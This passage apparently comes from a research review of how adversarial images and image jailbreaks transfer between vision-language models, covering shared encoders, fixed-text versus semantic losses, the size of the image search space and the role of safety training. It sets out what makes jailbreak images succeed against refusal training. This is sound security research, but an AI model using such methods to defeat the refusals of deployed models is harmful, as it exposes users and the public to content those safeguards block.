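Commercial and open models may use similar image encoders, which would help an attack built on one encoder work on another. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they moved untargeted attacks between models with the same language model but different encoders. Images built on FARE lowered the CIDEr score of the model with standard CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9, but images built on CLIP lowered FARE's score only from 117.9 to 114.1. They also describe transfer between AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G as strong, but images built on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by only 15 points, less than the 21-point drop for the unrelated FARE.

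Sharing an encoder can't be the whole explanation, because many of Schaeffer and colleagues' models had the same encoder and jailbreaks still failed to transfer between them. Transfer failed even between two models that started from identical weights but learned in a different order how to connect the encoder to the language model. An image may therefore need to affect that connection in a particular way to produce a jailbreak, whereas a caption attack that makes the features resemble those of a cat can rely on every model having learned to describe cats.

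This suggests that the surrogate loss explains how well attacks transfer better than the goal does. The caption attacks that transfer well mostly match image features, while the older image jailbreaks maximised the probability of fixed texts through a whole model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Bailey and colleagues also failed to show transfer for an image attack that was not a jailbreak, even after optimising it on two models. Attacks that use a fixed-text loss may therefore transfer badly whatever their goal.

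Cui, Li and colleagues tested directly how the loss affects jailbreaks. Replacing a loss that requires exact wording with one that allows different wording with a similar meaning raised average success on the four models in the table from 40% to 58%. Removing the restrictions on the kinds of image the search could produce had a larger effect, reducing success from 58% to 30%. The researchers still attribute the earlier failures mainly to the loss.

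Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom, which fits the importance of restrictions. They estimate that there are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with at most 10^100 text suffixes in Zou and colleagues' attack. With so many options, the search could easily find a pattern that works on only one model. But the number of possible images can't be decisive by itself, and the search's objective must also matter. A perturbation budget of 8/255 still leaves roughly 10^970,000 versions of an image that size, yet caption attacks with small budgets transfer well.

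Differences in safety training may explain why jailbreaks transfer less well to commercial models. A caption attack only has to change how the model interprets the image, whereas a jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Cui, Li and colleagues found that images built on LLaVA-1.6 transferred less well than those built on other models, which they attribute to LLaVA-1.6's weak safety training. The model answered 80% of one set of harmful requests without any attack, so the search for effective images had few refusals to overcome.

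In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, images jailbroke each open model in fewer than 500 steps whether or not its language model had received safety training, and that training made no difference to transfer. But they note that building a vision-language model can accidentally remove some of the language model's safety training. Their comparison may therefore have included few models that refused reliably, and it is weak evidence about commercial systems whose developers train the finished model to refuse.
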